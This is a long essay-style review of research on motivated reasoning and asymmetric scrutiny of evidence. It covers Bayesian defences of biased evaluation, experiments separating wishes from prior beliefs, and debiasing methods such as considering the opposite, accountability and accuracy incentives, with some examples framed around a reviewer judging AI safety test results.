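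Kelly also objects to the milder view, which he finds in Lord and colleagues, that people with well-founded opinions may give contrary studies less weight. He argues that the order in which someone reads two studies should not affect what it is reasonable to believe, yet this policy favours whichever study comes first. Suppose the reviewer who counts her prior belief twice starts undecided, at 50%, and sees one "safe" and one "unsafe" result from equally good tests. If "safe" comes first, she ends with a 22% chance that the model is unsafe, and if "unsafe" comes first, she ends with 78%. Counting the prior only once gives the correct answer, 50%, in either order, so Koehler's defence survives Kelly's objection if the reader does that.

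How closely people check a piece of evidence can also depend on the order in which they see it, because they look hardest at whatever contradicts the view they already hold. Kelly does not think this makes the resulting beliefs unreasonable. Someone who has found a flaw in a result, or thought of another explanation for it, knows something that a less careful reader does not. For example, if a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, a supporter may conclude that the penalty deters murder. An opponent is more likely to look for another explanation, such as some other difference between the states. If she finds a plausible one, she should be less persuaded by the same figures than the supporter is.

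The same reasoning applies when someone searches for flaws because they want to find them. Kelly's example is the philosopher Robert Nozick, who openly wanted to find flaws in arguments that people lack knowledge or free will. If he found a real flaw, he had as good a reason to reject the argument as someone who found the same flaw but hoped the argument was right. His reason was not as good if his wish made him overrate a weak objection. On this view, the value of a particular finding depends on whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. Testing whether wishes do start such searches requires experiments that vary wishes and prior beliefs independently.

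Kelly distinguishes the practical decision to keep checking from the belief a person ends up with. Someone may reasonably stop thinking about an argument because she has a plane to catch, but that does not affect how strong the argument is. He also thinks scientists are right to spend more effort on results their theories cannot explain than on results that fit. This seems right as a way to find new theories, but it is less useful to someone who must certify that a result is sound, since her decision may rest on the results that fit.

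### Can the same evidence push reasonable people apart?

Kelly's readers end up with different beliefs because they found different flaws or explanations. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that two people who make no mistakes can move in opposite directions even when they agree on how the evidence depends on the facts. This can happen when the evidence also depends on something else about which they disagree, but not when it depends only on whether the claim is true. Suppose two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. If one thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, they will draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

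Jern and colleagues apply the idea to the capital punishment experiment. They imagine Alice, who is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree. She also assumes that studies usually find the truth when the experts are right, and are equally likely to go either way when the experts are wrong. Two conflicting studies then suggest to her that the experts are wrong. Since she thinks the experts probably deny deterrence, her confidence in it should rise, from 80% to 88% with the numbers Jern and colleagues use. Bob, who holds the opposite views, goes from 20% to 12%.

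This depends on Alice thinking the experts disagree with her. MacCoun notes that both groups of students in the actual experiment believed the existing evidence favoured their own side. If Alice instead thinks there is an 80% chance the experts agree with her, the same two studies should lower her belief from 80% to 69%. The students might have thought the experts had misread the evidence, but nobody asked them. Jern and colleagues offer a second explanation that does not involve experts, in which Alice's belief rises from 80% to about 85%. They claim only that explanations of this kind are plausible and that the experiment cannot rule them out. When they chose the probabilities at random, two people's beliefs moved apart in about 5% to 12% of trials.

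Even Alice cannot ignore a study that contradicts her. If she reads only that one, her belief in deterrence should fall to 67%.

Dorst raises a more general difficulty in *Rational Polarization*. He also thinks polarization can be rational, but he argues that standard Bayesian assumptions cannot make it so when people can predict it, whatever their background beliefs. He explains in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that predictable changes in belief violate the martingale property. Under those assumptions, a person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs she might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. The reviewer's beliefs meet this requirement. She has an 82% chance of seeing "safe" and ending at about 1%, and an 18% chance of seeing "unsafe" and ending at 50%, so the average is 10%.

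Alice passes it too, because she does not know in advance that the studies will conflict. If both had contradicted her, her confidence would have fallen to 54%. So Jern and colleagues can explain why two people diverge after a particular pair of studies, but not why someone should expect to become more confident in her own side year after year. If a reviewer can predict that another round of tests will make her more confident that a model is safe, whatever the model is like, then either her current estimate of its safety is too low or she will handle the results badly.

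### How reasonable checking can skew a shared record

Suppose a group receives two findings with equally serious faults, one concluding that a model is safe and the other that it is unsafe. The reviewers expect the model to be safe, so they examine the "unsafe" finding closely, discover its fault and correctly reject it. They accept the "safe" finding after a brief look. Each decision may have been a sensible use of their time, but the only finding left in the record is faulty and supports what they already thought.

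Kelly compares this kind of selection to an invisible hand, which over time favours the beliefs people started with. He does not think it makes people unreasonable if they are unaware of it. If your only source of information about a man called Leopold passes on everything bad about him and nothing good, you can reasonably think badly of him until you learn about this selection, but then you have to adjust. Similarly, people who know that they check contrary evidence harder should be less confident in the beliefs this has favoured.

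Kelly is writing about one person's beliefs, and a shared record probably makes the problem worse, because a later reader may not know which findings someone examined for a week and which they skimmed. If she treats the record as a fair sample, she will be too sure that the model is safe. The poorly checked "safe" results may then make the next "unsafe" result seem even more surprising to her, so that she checks it even harder.

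Reviewers who started with different beliefs would offset some of this by looking for faults in different findings. A group whose members all expect the same answer lacks this protection, however careful they are, but it can still record how thoroughly it checked each finding. A later reader could then give more weight to an "unsafe" finding that survived a long search for faults than to a "safe" one that nobody checked.

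## Is the extra checking caused by wishes or by prior beliefs?

Wishes and prior beliefs probably both cause extra checking, but most experiments cannot separate their effects. People tend to want their existing beliefs to be true, so an unwelcome result is usually also surprising. When researchers do separate the two causes, the effect of wishes looks modest, and in some settings it disappears.

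### Why the two causes are hard to separate

Suppose two reviewers read a report that a drug does not work. One helped develop the drug and hopes it works. The other has no stake but has read several earlier trials in which it did well. Both examine the report's methods closely. The developer has probably read the earlier trials too, so nobody can tell from his behaviour whether his hopes made any difference.

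Koehler recognised this difficulty in 1993. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, explain why it persists. People who are sure of something because they want to believe it respond to new information much as people who are sure of it because of earlier evidence do. A researcher can ask both groups what they believed before and after reading a study, but she can't tell whether either group changed their minds by the right amount unless she also knows how strong the study should have seemed to each.

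The political scientists Druckman and McGrath have made this criticism of research on climate change. Someone who wants only the truth but distrusts climate scientists may discount their reports and end up far from the scientific consensus. The usual experiments cannot distinguish this person from someone who rejects the same reports because their conclusions are unwelcome. There is therefore little clear evidence about how common motivated reasoning about the climate is. The distinction matters in practice because a more trusted messenger might persuade the first person but not the second.

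Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, make a similar criticism of experiments that use political identity as a proxy for people's wishes. One of their examples is a 2013 experiment by Dan Kahan using the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems whose intuitive answers are wrong. Kahan told participants that the test measured open-minded thinking. He then told some that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and told others that sceptics do. Participants on the left thought the test more valid in the first case, and those on the right in the second. The disagreement was widest among those who had scored highest on the test.

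Kahan's experiment doesn't show that clever people are better at protecting their side, because reversing the result changed both whether it made a participant's side look good and whether it fitted what she already believed. A left-wing participant may sincerely think, after years of hearing both sides, that people who accept climate change are more open-minded. A test that ranks the sceptics higher would then look faulty to her even if she didn't mind which group won.

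The 51 political experiments that Ditto and his colleagues pooled have the same ambiguity. Wishes and prior beliefs both contributed to the average gap of about half a standard deviation, but it is unknown how much each contributed.

Political identity is also a rather poor measure of what a person wants. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that some conservatives strongly favour climate policies and some liberals strongly oppose them, so an experimenter who infers wishes from political identity will get these people's wishes backwards. Comparisons between parties could therefore understate the effect of wishes as well as overstate it.

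### What people's beliefs cannot reveal

Better measurement of beliefs may not solve the problem. Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, models people who want to be accurate but also want to reach a particular conclusion. He shows that each of them has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imagined person who wants only to be accurate but holds exactly the same beliefs after seeing any evidence.

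A simplified version shows how this can happen. Write a belief as odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Then

odds after = w × odds before × strength of the evidence

where the strength of the evidence is how many times likelier it is if the claim is true than if it is false, and w is the pull of the wish. If there is no wish, w is 1 and the formula is Bayes' rule.

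Suppose the evidence so far gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, but a hopeful reader's wish multiplies those odds by 4, so she reports 50%. She then reads a new study whose results are three times likelier if the claim is false, and she goes down to 25%. Another reader has no wish, but earlier evidence has brought him to 50%, and the new study takes him to 25% as well. The two will also respond identically to any further study, because the first reader's wish has the same effect as a different prior belief.

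Little concludes that comparing how people with different politics or different priors respond to information has no value for detecting motivated reasoning.

A wish about one thing can also distort beliefs about another. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* models people who have wishes about only a few core beliefs and want to be accurate about everything. To keep their beliefs coherent, they may distort their view of something they don't care about in itself, such as the accuracy of a test. Take the reviewer from the earlier example, who thought a test of an AI model had an 80% chance of being sound. If the evidence so far makes the model 60% likely to be safe, an "unsafe" result should leave her 76% sure of the test. If wishful thinking has already raised her belief in the model's safety to 90%, the same result leaves her only 44% sure of the test. She reasons correctly about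 the test given her prior belief, and she may have no feelings about the test itself, but her wish still causes her to check it harder because it raised that prior belief.

Wishes and prior beliefs overlap as explanations, since some prior beliefs come from wishes. If the reviewer's colleagues asked why she doubted the test, she could truthfully answer that the result was improbable given what she believed, even if she believed it because of a wish.

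The equivalence in this example holds only if the wish counts once. If it biases how a reader interprets every new study, its effect can be distinguished from that of a prior. Suppose she starts at 50% and sees two equally strong studies, one on each side. She should return to 50%. But if her wish multiplies the odds of the conclusion she wants by 1.5 each time, she ends at 69%. Her prior can't explain that shift if she and the researcher agree on how strong the studies are. Most of the designs below can detect a wish only if it keeps acting in this way.

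Little and Nunnari accept that almost no design could detect a wish that affects only prior beliefs. They consider this kind of wish less harmful, because people with different priors eventually agree if they see enough evidence. But that requires people to keep getting evidence and to judge it properly, and someone who has to decide next week may not have enough.

Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that scholars now mostly agree that experimenters must create the wish themselves, but argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly. This may be partly because theories of motivated reasoning are vague about where a wish acts. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, notes that most of these theories are stated only in words, and proposes a computational model instead.

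### Comparing people with the right answer

Researchers can also measure each person's prior belief and give them evidence of known strength. Bayes' rule then gives the belief each person should reach from that prior.

Tappin and colleagues tried this with 501 Americans. Participants read 16 real statements from fact-checking websites, such as that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under President Trump. Eight of the statements would favour the Democrats if true, and eight would favour the Republicans. Participants gave the probability that each statement was true, then saw a signal, the word "true" or "false", which they knew was right two times out of three. Later they judged all the statements again. Someone who began at 60% should have moved to 75% after seeing "true" and to 43% after seeing "false".

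The researchers tested whether people who think analytically are more politically biased, as Kahan's results had suggested, and found little sign of it. Participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test ended closer to the correct figures, with a rank correlation of −0.20 between test score and average error. On a second measure of error, based on ratios, the correlation was −0.06 and not statistically significant.

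High scorers shifted their beliefs further than low scorers after signals that favoured their party, and less far after signals that did not, as a theory of clever partisans would predict. But this was mostly because low scorers had the opposite of the expected bias. They tended to shift too far after unwelcome signals and not far enough after welcome ones, while high scorers were near the correct answer in both cases.

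A second study measured how informative participants thought the signals were, instead of assuming they accepted the two-in-three figure. For each extra question participants got right on the seven-question test, their beliefs moved 1.5 percentage points further toward a welcome signal, relative to the Bayesian answer (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.2). For unwelcome signals the estimate was 0.5 points, and the true effect could easily be zero. Tappin and colleagues again emphasise that analytic people were closer to the correct answer overall. That seems fair, though the larger effect for welcome signals leaves some room for a political bias among the better reasoners.

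These results contradict Taber and Lodge less directly than they might seem to. Taber and Lodge's knowledgeable students read arguments, which they could attack using what they knew. The word "false" has no premises or sample size to attack. Tappin and colleagues had to simplify the evidence to make the right answer calculable, which removed most of what people could have scrutinised.

### Good and bad news about oneself

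Economists have used similar designs to study news about people's own abilities, where wishes should be strong. A participant might estimate the chance that she did better than most others on an intelligence test, then receive a signal of known accuracy. Good and bad signals are equally informative, so each should change the logarithm of her odds by the same amount in opposite directions. If good news changes it more, her prior belief cannot be the reason, because the calculation already accounts for it.

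Eil and Rao (2011) and Möbius and colleagues (2022) reported that people give more weight to good news about themselves than to bad news, but this difference does not always appear. In another experiment with an intelligence test, two identical signals about a participant's performance could be independent or one signal repeated, in which case the second added nothing. Participants who saw two flattering signals thought independence was about 4 percentage points more likely than those who saw two unflattering ones did. This gap is a sign of motivated reasoning, but it was too small to produce a significant asymmetry in participants' later beliefs about their own performance.

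Wishes may have their effect later, on memory. Little and Nunnari cite several recent experiments in which people remembered pleasant information better than unpleasant information, for instance about their scores on an intelligence test or the success of their investments. A person could respond correctly to bad news at first and gradually forget it. But recall is hard to interpret too, because someone who has forgotten a result may guess the more flattering one, which would look like selective memory.

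### A message that should be equally believable either way

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2024) found a way to use realistic political questions without knowing what people's prior beliefs rest on. He asked participants factual questions about subjects such as crime, immigration, climate change and gun laws, and had them give their median guess, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.

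Participants then received a message that the true answer was higher than their guess, or that it was lower. They did not know whether the message came from a source that always told the truth or from one that never did. They had to judge how likely the message was to be true.

A person without motivated reasoning should trust both messages equally. Let t be the chance, before the message arrives, that the source is truthful, and let q be the chance that the answer is higher than the guess. If the message is "higher", then

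P(truthful | "higher") = t × q / (t × q + (1 − t) × (1 − q))

Because the guess is a median, q is one half, and the formula reduces to t whether the message is "higher" or "lower". The participant can therefore learn about the answer from the message, but not about the source. This is true however extreme the guess is, so a participant's earlier reading and political experience cannot justify trusting one message more than the other.

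Participants nevertheless rated messages that favoured their own party as 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true. This is some of the best evidence that wishes affect how people judge information. If participants' wishes had affected only their prior beliefs, their guesses would already have reflected those wishes, and the two messages would have seemed equally trustworthy. So their preference for one party must have influenced them again when they read the message.

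The result depends on people stating their medians accurately. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 54.5% chance that the answer lies on her party's side of her stated median, and that the two sources are equally likely. She should then give the favourable message a 54.5% chance of being true and the unfavourable one 45.5%, a gap of 9 points without any motivated reasoning. A fairly small error in the stated medians would be enough to produce this gap, although participants would have to err towards the other party on average, for instance because they wanted to appear moderate.

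Each message contained only one claim and no method, so participants had little to examine. Thaler's experiment is therefore evidence that wishes bias judgement, but not that they make people check for longer.

### Giving people a stake or a side

The most obvious way to separate wishes from prior beliefs is to compare people with similar beliefs but different stakes. Kunda came close to this in 1987, in an experiment that Tappin and colleagues describe. Participants read research that linked heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee judged the research more harshly than women who drank little, and more harshly than men, who had no reason to fear the disease.

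Men are a useful comparison because they may well have had similar views about coffee in general. But a woman who has drunk coffee for years without falling ill has a little evidence against the finding as well as a reason to dislike it. And although these women criticised the research, they substantially raised their estimates of their own risk after reading it.

Random assignment addresses the concern about personal experience. Ditto and Lopez randomly assigned people to be told that a green strip meant either illness or health. Other experimenters assign roles, such as which side of a case someone must argue. If a coin toss decides the role, the people on each side should have the same prior beliefs on average, so any later difference between them must come from the role.

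That difference could still arise in several ways without a biased reading of the evidence. Writing an argument brings to mind reasons that the writer would not otherwise have thought of, and some participants may report whatever opinion they think the experimenter expects. Some experimenters therefore also vary *when* people learn their side. A person who reads the evidence before learning her side cannot have read it with that side in mind.

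Little and Nunnari used this idea in two experiments, each with about 1,500 Americans. It works because, as Kelly argued, the order in which a person sees the evidence should not affect her final belief. If a fact counts for more when she learns it first, it has probably changed how she handled the later evidence.

In the first experiment, participants considered six real proposals from state ballots, such as a plan to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Politicians of both parties had supported and opposed each proposal, so the researchers could truthfully show some participants two Democratic supporters and two Republican opponents, and show others the reverse. Participants also read a short passage for or against the proposal, either before or after seeing the politicians. If people want their party to be right, those who saw the politicians first, and so already knew their party's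 position, should have judged a passage that contradicted it more harshly.

The second experiment used randomly assigned sides instead of party positions. Participants had to write an argument for or against each of three proposals, and could win a bonus if the researchers found their argument more persuasive than another participant's. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposal, and others afterwards. The table shows how many percentage points the party's position or the assigned side changed participants' own support for a proposal.

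| | Effect of own party supporting it | Effect of having to argue for it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned after the other information | 12.5 | 7.1 |
| Learned before the other information | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| Difference due to order | −0.8 | 4.7 |

Knowing the party's position first made no detectable difference, and the estimate is precise enough to make an advantage of much more than 1 point unlikely. Participants' loyalties still mattered, since a party's support helped a proposal more than twice as much as a favourable passage did. Participants seem to have treated that support as information about whether the proposal was good.

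The same participants showed the familiar bias in ratings. They rated passages that agreed with their earlier view about 10 points higher out of 100 than passages that disagreed, and they also rated a passage higher if it agreed with the party position they had just learned. Many researchers would have called this motivated reasoning, but the party's position had no more influence on people's conclusions when they knew it from the start than when they learned it later. Lopsided ratings are therefore weak evidence that wishes are the cause. However, Little and Nunnari had to use fairly neutral proposals, because everyone already knows where the parties stand on issues like abortion. People may not have cared much whether their party was right about ranked-choice voting.

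Having to argue a side affected how people read. The assigned side had a 4.7-point larger effect when people knew it in advance (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 7). For comparison, switching from entirely unfavourable to entirely favourable information raised support by about 10 points. The groups differed slightly in their initial support, but the effect was significant whether or not the researchers adjusted for this.

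How the bias worked is less certain. Participants reported their support after each piece of information, and those who knew they would argue for a proposal came to support it more as they read. This shift accounted for about half of the order effect. Participants who knew their side while reading were also more likely to use the pieces that helped it in their arguments. However, they were not reliably better at remembering helpful phrases, and information in general did not influence them significantly less. Selective attention is the most likely explanation, but the researchers chose the tests that support it after seeing the data.

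These participants also may not have wanted the proposal to be good. The bonus rewarded a persuasive argument, whether or not the proposal was good. Someone looking for material for a speech will notice the useful parts even if they don't care whether the speech is true. The effect may therefore be more relevant to advocates than to people who merely hope for a result.

Little and Nunnari cite several earlier experiments in which people also absorbed evidence differently if they learned their role or incentive before seeing it. An exception is a 2025 experiment by Pace and colleagues, in which participants chose what to consume instead of what to argue, and the order made no similar difference.

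### Treating weak evidence as strong

Most of the debate concerns why people reject good evidence, but Jettinghoff (2025), in *Believe What You Will*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of British Columbia, looks at why they accept weak evidence. He argues that the Bayesian explanation covers only half of the asymmetry. It may be reasonable to doubt a careful study that contradicts a great deal of earlier work, but that does not explain why people start to count an anecdote as evidence when they like its conclusion. In four studies, his participants did this with anecdotes and the opinion of a single non-expert.

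This objection is weaker than it looks, because higher ratings for agreeable anecdotes do not by themselves rule out prior beliefs as the cause. A Bayesian also raises her opinion of a source that agrees with her, as the reviewer did when her test returned "safe". For the same reason, a person might think better of a stranger who says something she has good grounds to believe. The upgrade should be small if the claim was already likely, and an anecdote still describes only one case.

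Jettinghoff's later studies are harder to explain by prior beliefs alone. He asked people what should guide their factual beliefs, and many approved of letting social, emotional and especially moral goals play a part alongside accuracy. Those who approved of social and emotional influences showed a self-serving bias, while those who disapproved showed no sign of one. If the bias came only from prior beliefs, it is not obvious why it would depend on whether people approve of wishful thinking. However, the studies did not assign people to these views, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In the last two experiments, even people who said that only evidence should count treated anecdotes as evidence when they had a moral reason to do so.

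These findings also complicate Kunda's account, in which people believe they are being objective and do not notice the influence of their wishes. Some of Jettinghoff's participants apparently saw nothing wrong with that influence.

### How much do wishes explain?

After researchers account for prior beliefs, the effect of wishes ranges from nothing detectable to about 9 points on a 100-point scale. It is largest in Thaler's experiment, in which people judged whether a source was truthful on politically charged questions. It is about half that size among people who know they will have to defend a side. It seems to disappear when people evaluate a neutral proposal that their party happens to support, and experiments on news about people's own abilities do not always find it. These figures exclude any influence that wishes had already had on prior beliefs, so they capture only the part of the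 effect that researchers can isolate.

Little and Nunnari suggest, based on two recent experiments, that wishes may also have more influence when the right answer is hard to see. Exley and Kessler (2024) found that people make basic addition mistakes when the wrong total lets them believe something more pleasant. Hagenbach and Saucet (2025) used a game in which someone else chooses whether to disclose information, so players should be suspicious of what is missing. Players applied this suspicion better when taking the information at face value would have been unwelcome. Both tasks had a correct answer, so differences in prior beliefs are less likely to explain the results. As with Dawson's card puzzle, people seem to have reasoned more carefully when they disliked the conclusion.

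Most of these experiments measured what people believed or trusted, and few measured how hard they checked. Ditto and Lopez's saliva test is still the clearest evidence that a wish prolongs checking. Emerson and colleagues counted the errors reviewers caught but did not control what the reviewers hoped to find. Little and Nunnari assigned people a side but planted no errors for them to catch. A more direct test would randomly assign reviewers a stake in a study's conclusion and count how many of its planted errors they found.

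## Can accountability, considering the opposite or more time make evaluation more even?

Some of these methods help, but none works reliably in every setting. The most promising is to ask people whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. Having to justify a judgement helps only under certain conditions, and extra time can make people treat welcome and unwelcome arguments less evenly.

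### Asking about the opposite result

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tried to remove the bias that Lord and Lepper had helped to demonstrate in 1979. They again gave students with strong views on capital punishment one study on each side. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror weighing evidence, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the same study had produced the opposite result. A third group received neither instruction.

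Students who tried to be fair were about as biased as those who received no advice, but the bias largely disappeared among students who considered the opposite.

A second experiment concerned how people judge personality. People who want to know whether a stranger is outgoing, for example, tend to ask questions that can only confirm it. Considering the opposite again helped more than trying to be fair. Across the two experiments, the researchers prompted people to consider the opposite either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

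The students were probably not just trying to please the experimenters. If they had been, telling them to "be unbiased" should have worked at least as well as asking them to consider the opposite, because it states more plainly what an experimenter hopes to see. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, because Lord and colleagues tested only 150 people across both experiments and divided them into several groups.

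### Why is "be fair" not enough?

An instruction to be fair gives most people nothing to change, because they already think they are being fair. A reader who objects to a study's small sample can ask herself whether the objection is fair and correctly answer that it is. Asking how she would have judged the opposite result makes her check whether the small sample would have bothered her if she had liked the conclusion.

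This fits Lord and colleagues' explanation that people are biased because they fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current view. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two other explanations. People who have two opposite possibilities in mind may split the difference, or they may feel less certain and choose an answer near the middle. Either would make ratings more even without anyone examining the study more carefully.

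Ratings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the answer matters to anyone who relies on reviewers to catch mistakes. In the earlier example, a reviewer who reads everything once is as even-handed as one who reads everything three times, but misses about twice as many flaws. A reviewer who realises she has been harder on an unwelcome study could respond by going easier on it, when she should instead be harder on the welcome one.

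The question can also remove some legitimate doubt. As Koehler argued, a surprising result is a reason to suspect faults the report does not mention, so a reader might rightly trust the study more if it had come out the other way. The question works best for features anyone can see, such as sample size or the choice of control group.

### Later tests of considering the opposite

Many later tests concern other biases. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) examines anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just heard. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it.

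Considering the opposite can have only a small effect. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who considered the opposite of a high anchor gave the supplier a cost rating of 5.75 instead of 6.21. They also put the chance of using the supplier again at 68% instead of 74%. Both differences were about a third of a standard deviation and were statistically significant only in one-sided tests. The service rating did not reliably change.

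An experiment on lawsuits tested something closer to asymmetric scrutiny. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff had pairs negotiate a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. Some pairs first read about self-serving bias and listed the weaknesses of their own case. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. Listing weaknesses seems to have counteracted the effect of having a side, although a settlement doesn't show that either person judged the case correctly.

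Asking for too many objections can backfire. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) examines hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable after it has happened. Participants who had to list many ways things could have turned out differently found it hard, and they took the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome had been likely. A reviewer who struggles to think of a tenth objection to a welcome finding might similarly become more confident in it.

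Supplying the objections may avoid this problem. *Enhancing misinformation correction* compares ways to help people give up a belief after they learn that the research behind it was invented. Giving people arguments for the opposite hypothesis worked better than having them write explanations for both hypotheses before they read the research. But the result then depends on who chooses the arguments.

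### Prompts to reason scientifically

Drummond and Fischhoff (2019), in *Does “putting on your thinking cap” reduce myside bias*, tested whether people judge evidence more evenly after practising scientific reasoning. Participants who supported or opposed the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, each read a news-style article about the law's effect on young adults' access to health care. The article described either a study that found an improvement or one with a similar method that found none.

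Some participants took an 11-question test of scientific reasoning before reading the article, and others took it afterwards. In the third experiment, another group took the test first and was also told to apply their scientific thinking to the study. Everyone rated the evidence from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher the ratings were when the evidence agreed with the reader's view of the law.

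| | Test afterwards | Test first | Test first, plus instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (605 people) | 0.18 | 0.31 | – |
| Experiment 2 (870 people) | 0.66 | 0.65 | – |
| Experiment 3 (824 people) | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

Only the test with instructions reliably reduced the bias (p = 0.03). Drummond and Fischhoff also tried a numeracy test in the second experiment, but it made no reliable difference. They conclude that people need a clear signal to use their reasoning skills on the evidence in front of them.

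That is plausible, but the table supports it only weakly. Adding the instructions narrowed the gap by 0.10 points more than the test alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No group received the instructions without the test, so their separate effect is unknown. The comparison group in the third experiment was also the most biased of the three, which made an improvement easier to detect. About two-thirds of the improvement came from lower ratings for the agreeable study.

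In the last two experiments, participants also chose the best criticism of the study from three options. Those who had taken the test first chose correctly more often, at 81% compared with 73% in the second experiment and 77% compared with 69% in the third. Participants' ratings were biased, but when asked to identify a weakness, they chose the right one about equally often whether they liked the study's result or not.

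Mahoney's referees could stop checking whenever they liked, and those who agreed with the results mentioned the impossible number of children much less often. Perhaps journals should require reviewers to name the most serious weakness in every study, including those they admire. But picking a flaw from a list of three is much easier than finding one in a manuscript.

### When does accountability help?

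People who expect to justify their judgements often think harder about them, but they may put that effort into pleasing the audience or defending themselves. The psychologist Philip Tetlock showed this in several experiments in the 1980s. In *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (1983), he asked people for their views on controversial political issues. Those who expected to explain their views to someone whose opinions they didn't know considered more sides of each issue, while those who knew their listener was liberal or conservative moved their stated opinions towards the listener's.

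The timing of accountability matters too. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), Tetlock's participants read evidence from a murder case and then judged the defendant. Normally, the evidence they read first influenced them too much. This order effect disappeared if they knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, but not if they learned it afterwards, because by then they had already interpreted the later evidence in light of the earlier evidence.

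Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) found in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping with Accountability* that people who had already committed to an opinion responded to accountability by building up their defence of it.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this research and identified the conditions that encourage people to question their own reasoning. The table lists the main ones.

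| | Encourages self-criticism | Encourages conformity or self-defence |
|---|---|---|
| Audience's views | Unknown | Known |
| When people learn they must justify themselves | Before forming an opinion | After committing to one |
| What the audience judges | How they reached the decision | How the decision turned out |

The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask for reasons. People who answer for an outcome have a reason to defend an earlier decision that is going badly. If they answer instead for how they decided, they can admit the decision was wrong without admitting they were careless.

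Even under good conditions, thinking harder does not always improve judgment. Lerner and Tetlock discuss experiments in which people held accountable gave more weight to irrelevant details because they tried to use everything they had read. Reviewers who did this might reject more sound studies over trivial faults. *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach* cites psychologist Richard Larrick's related point that asking people to justify their choices helps only if they know a better way to choose.

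Workplaces often fail to meet the first condition in the table, because employees know what their managers want. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting about advertising copy with professionals from several agencies. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could encourage them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to. This fits an assumption in Tetlock's theory, described in *Accountability*, that people generally want to keep the approval of those who will judge them.

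Most of this research did not compare how hard people checked welcome and unwelcome findings, so applying it to asymmetric scrutiny is partly an inference. Answering to a manager who hopes a product will pass its tests may give even an indifferent reviewer a reason to prefer a pass. Answering to someone outside the project would remove some of that pressure, especially if that person also asked how carefully the reviewer had checked the accepted results.

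### Does paying for accuracy help?

Paying people to be accurate can make them fairer when they already know enough to answer correctly. In *Accuracy and Social Motivations Shape Judgements of (Mis)information* (2023), Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues paid Americans small sums for correctly judging whether news headlines were true. The payments reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mostly because people became more willing to believe true headlines that suited the other party. Payment therefore seems to have done more to stop people wrongly rejecting unwelcome claims than to make them suspicious of welcome ones.

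Some of that improvement may be a change in what people say rather than in what they believe. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found that small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions by more than half. People probably did not learn new facts in those few seconds, so many had apparently been giving the answer that flattered their party while knowing, or at least suspecting, that it was wrong.

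Payment helps much less with problems that people don't know how to solve, such as the card puzzle that Dawson and her colleagues used. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, offered participants in Kenya more than a month's income for correct answers to several reasoning problems. People spent about 40% longer on the problems but did hardly any better.

Paying reviewers for accuracy also requires someone to know the right answer. One solution would be to plant errors in some welcome and some unwelcome reports and pay reviewers for the errors they catch. They would also need to lose money for false alarms. Otherwise, they could earn more by objecting to everything.

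### Does haste make the asymmetry worse?

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, used time pressure to test how people judge arguments when they cannot think for long. About 1,000 Americans took part in the first experiment and more than 1,200 in the second. Each rated their agreement, on a scale of 0 to 100, with three arguments for and three against the view that humans are causing dangerous climate change.

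One group could take as long as they liked. The other had 28 seconds per argument and had to remember a pattern of five dots in a grid at the same time. In an earlier test, people had taken about 27 seconds on average just to read an argument, so many hurried participants must have had almost no time to think.

Extra time made people's judgements match their prior beliefs more closely, at least for arguments against climate change. People who believed in human-caused climate change agreed with these arguments about 8 points less when they had time to think. People who did not believe in it agreed 13 points more in the first experiment and 10 points more in the second. The gap between the two groups grew by roughly 20 points, although disbelievers were only about 15% of the sample. For arguments in favour of climate change, time made no detectable difference to either group.

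Deliberation did not strengthen the effect of party loyalty. Republicans who believed in climate change behaved like other believers and agreed less with the opposing arguments when they had more time. Bago and colleagues think people were probably trying to be accurate and using what they knew, but accept that defending existing beliefs could produce the same pattern.

They also found that time mattered most for unfamiliar arguments, and take this as indirect evidence against the idea that people were defending their beliefs. They argue that people should have stronger beliefs to defend when they know an argument well. That inference seems weak, because someone who has heard an argument many times may have a rebuttal ready and need no extra time.

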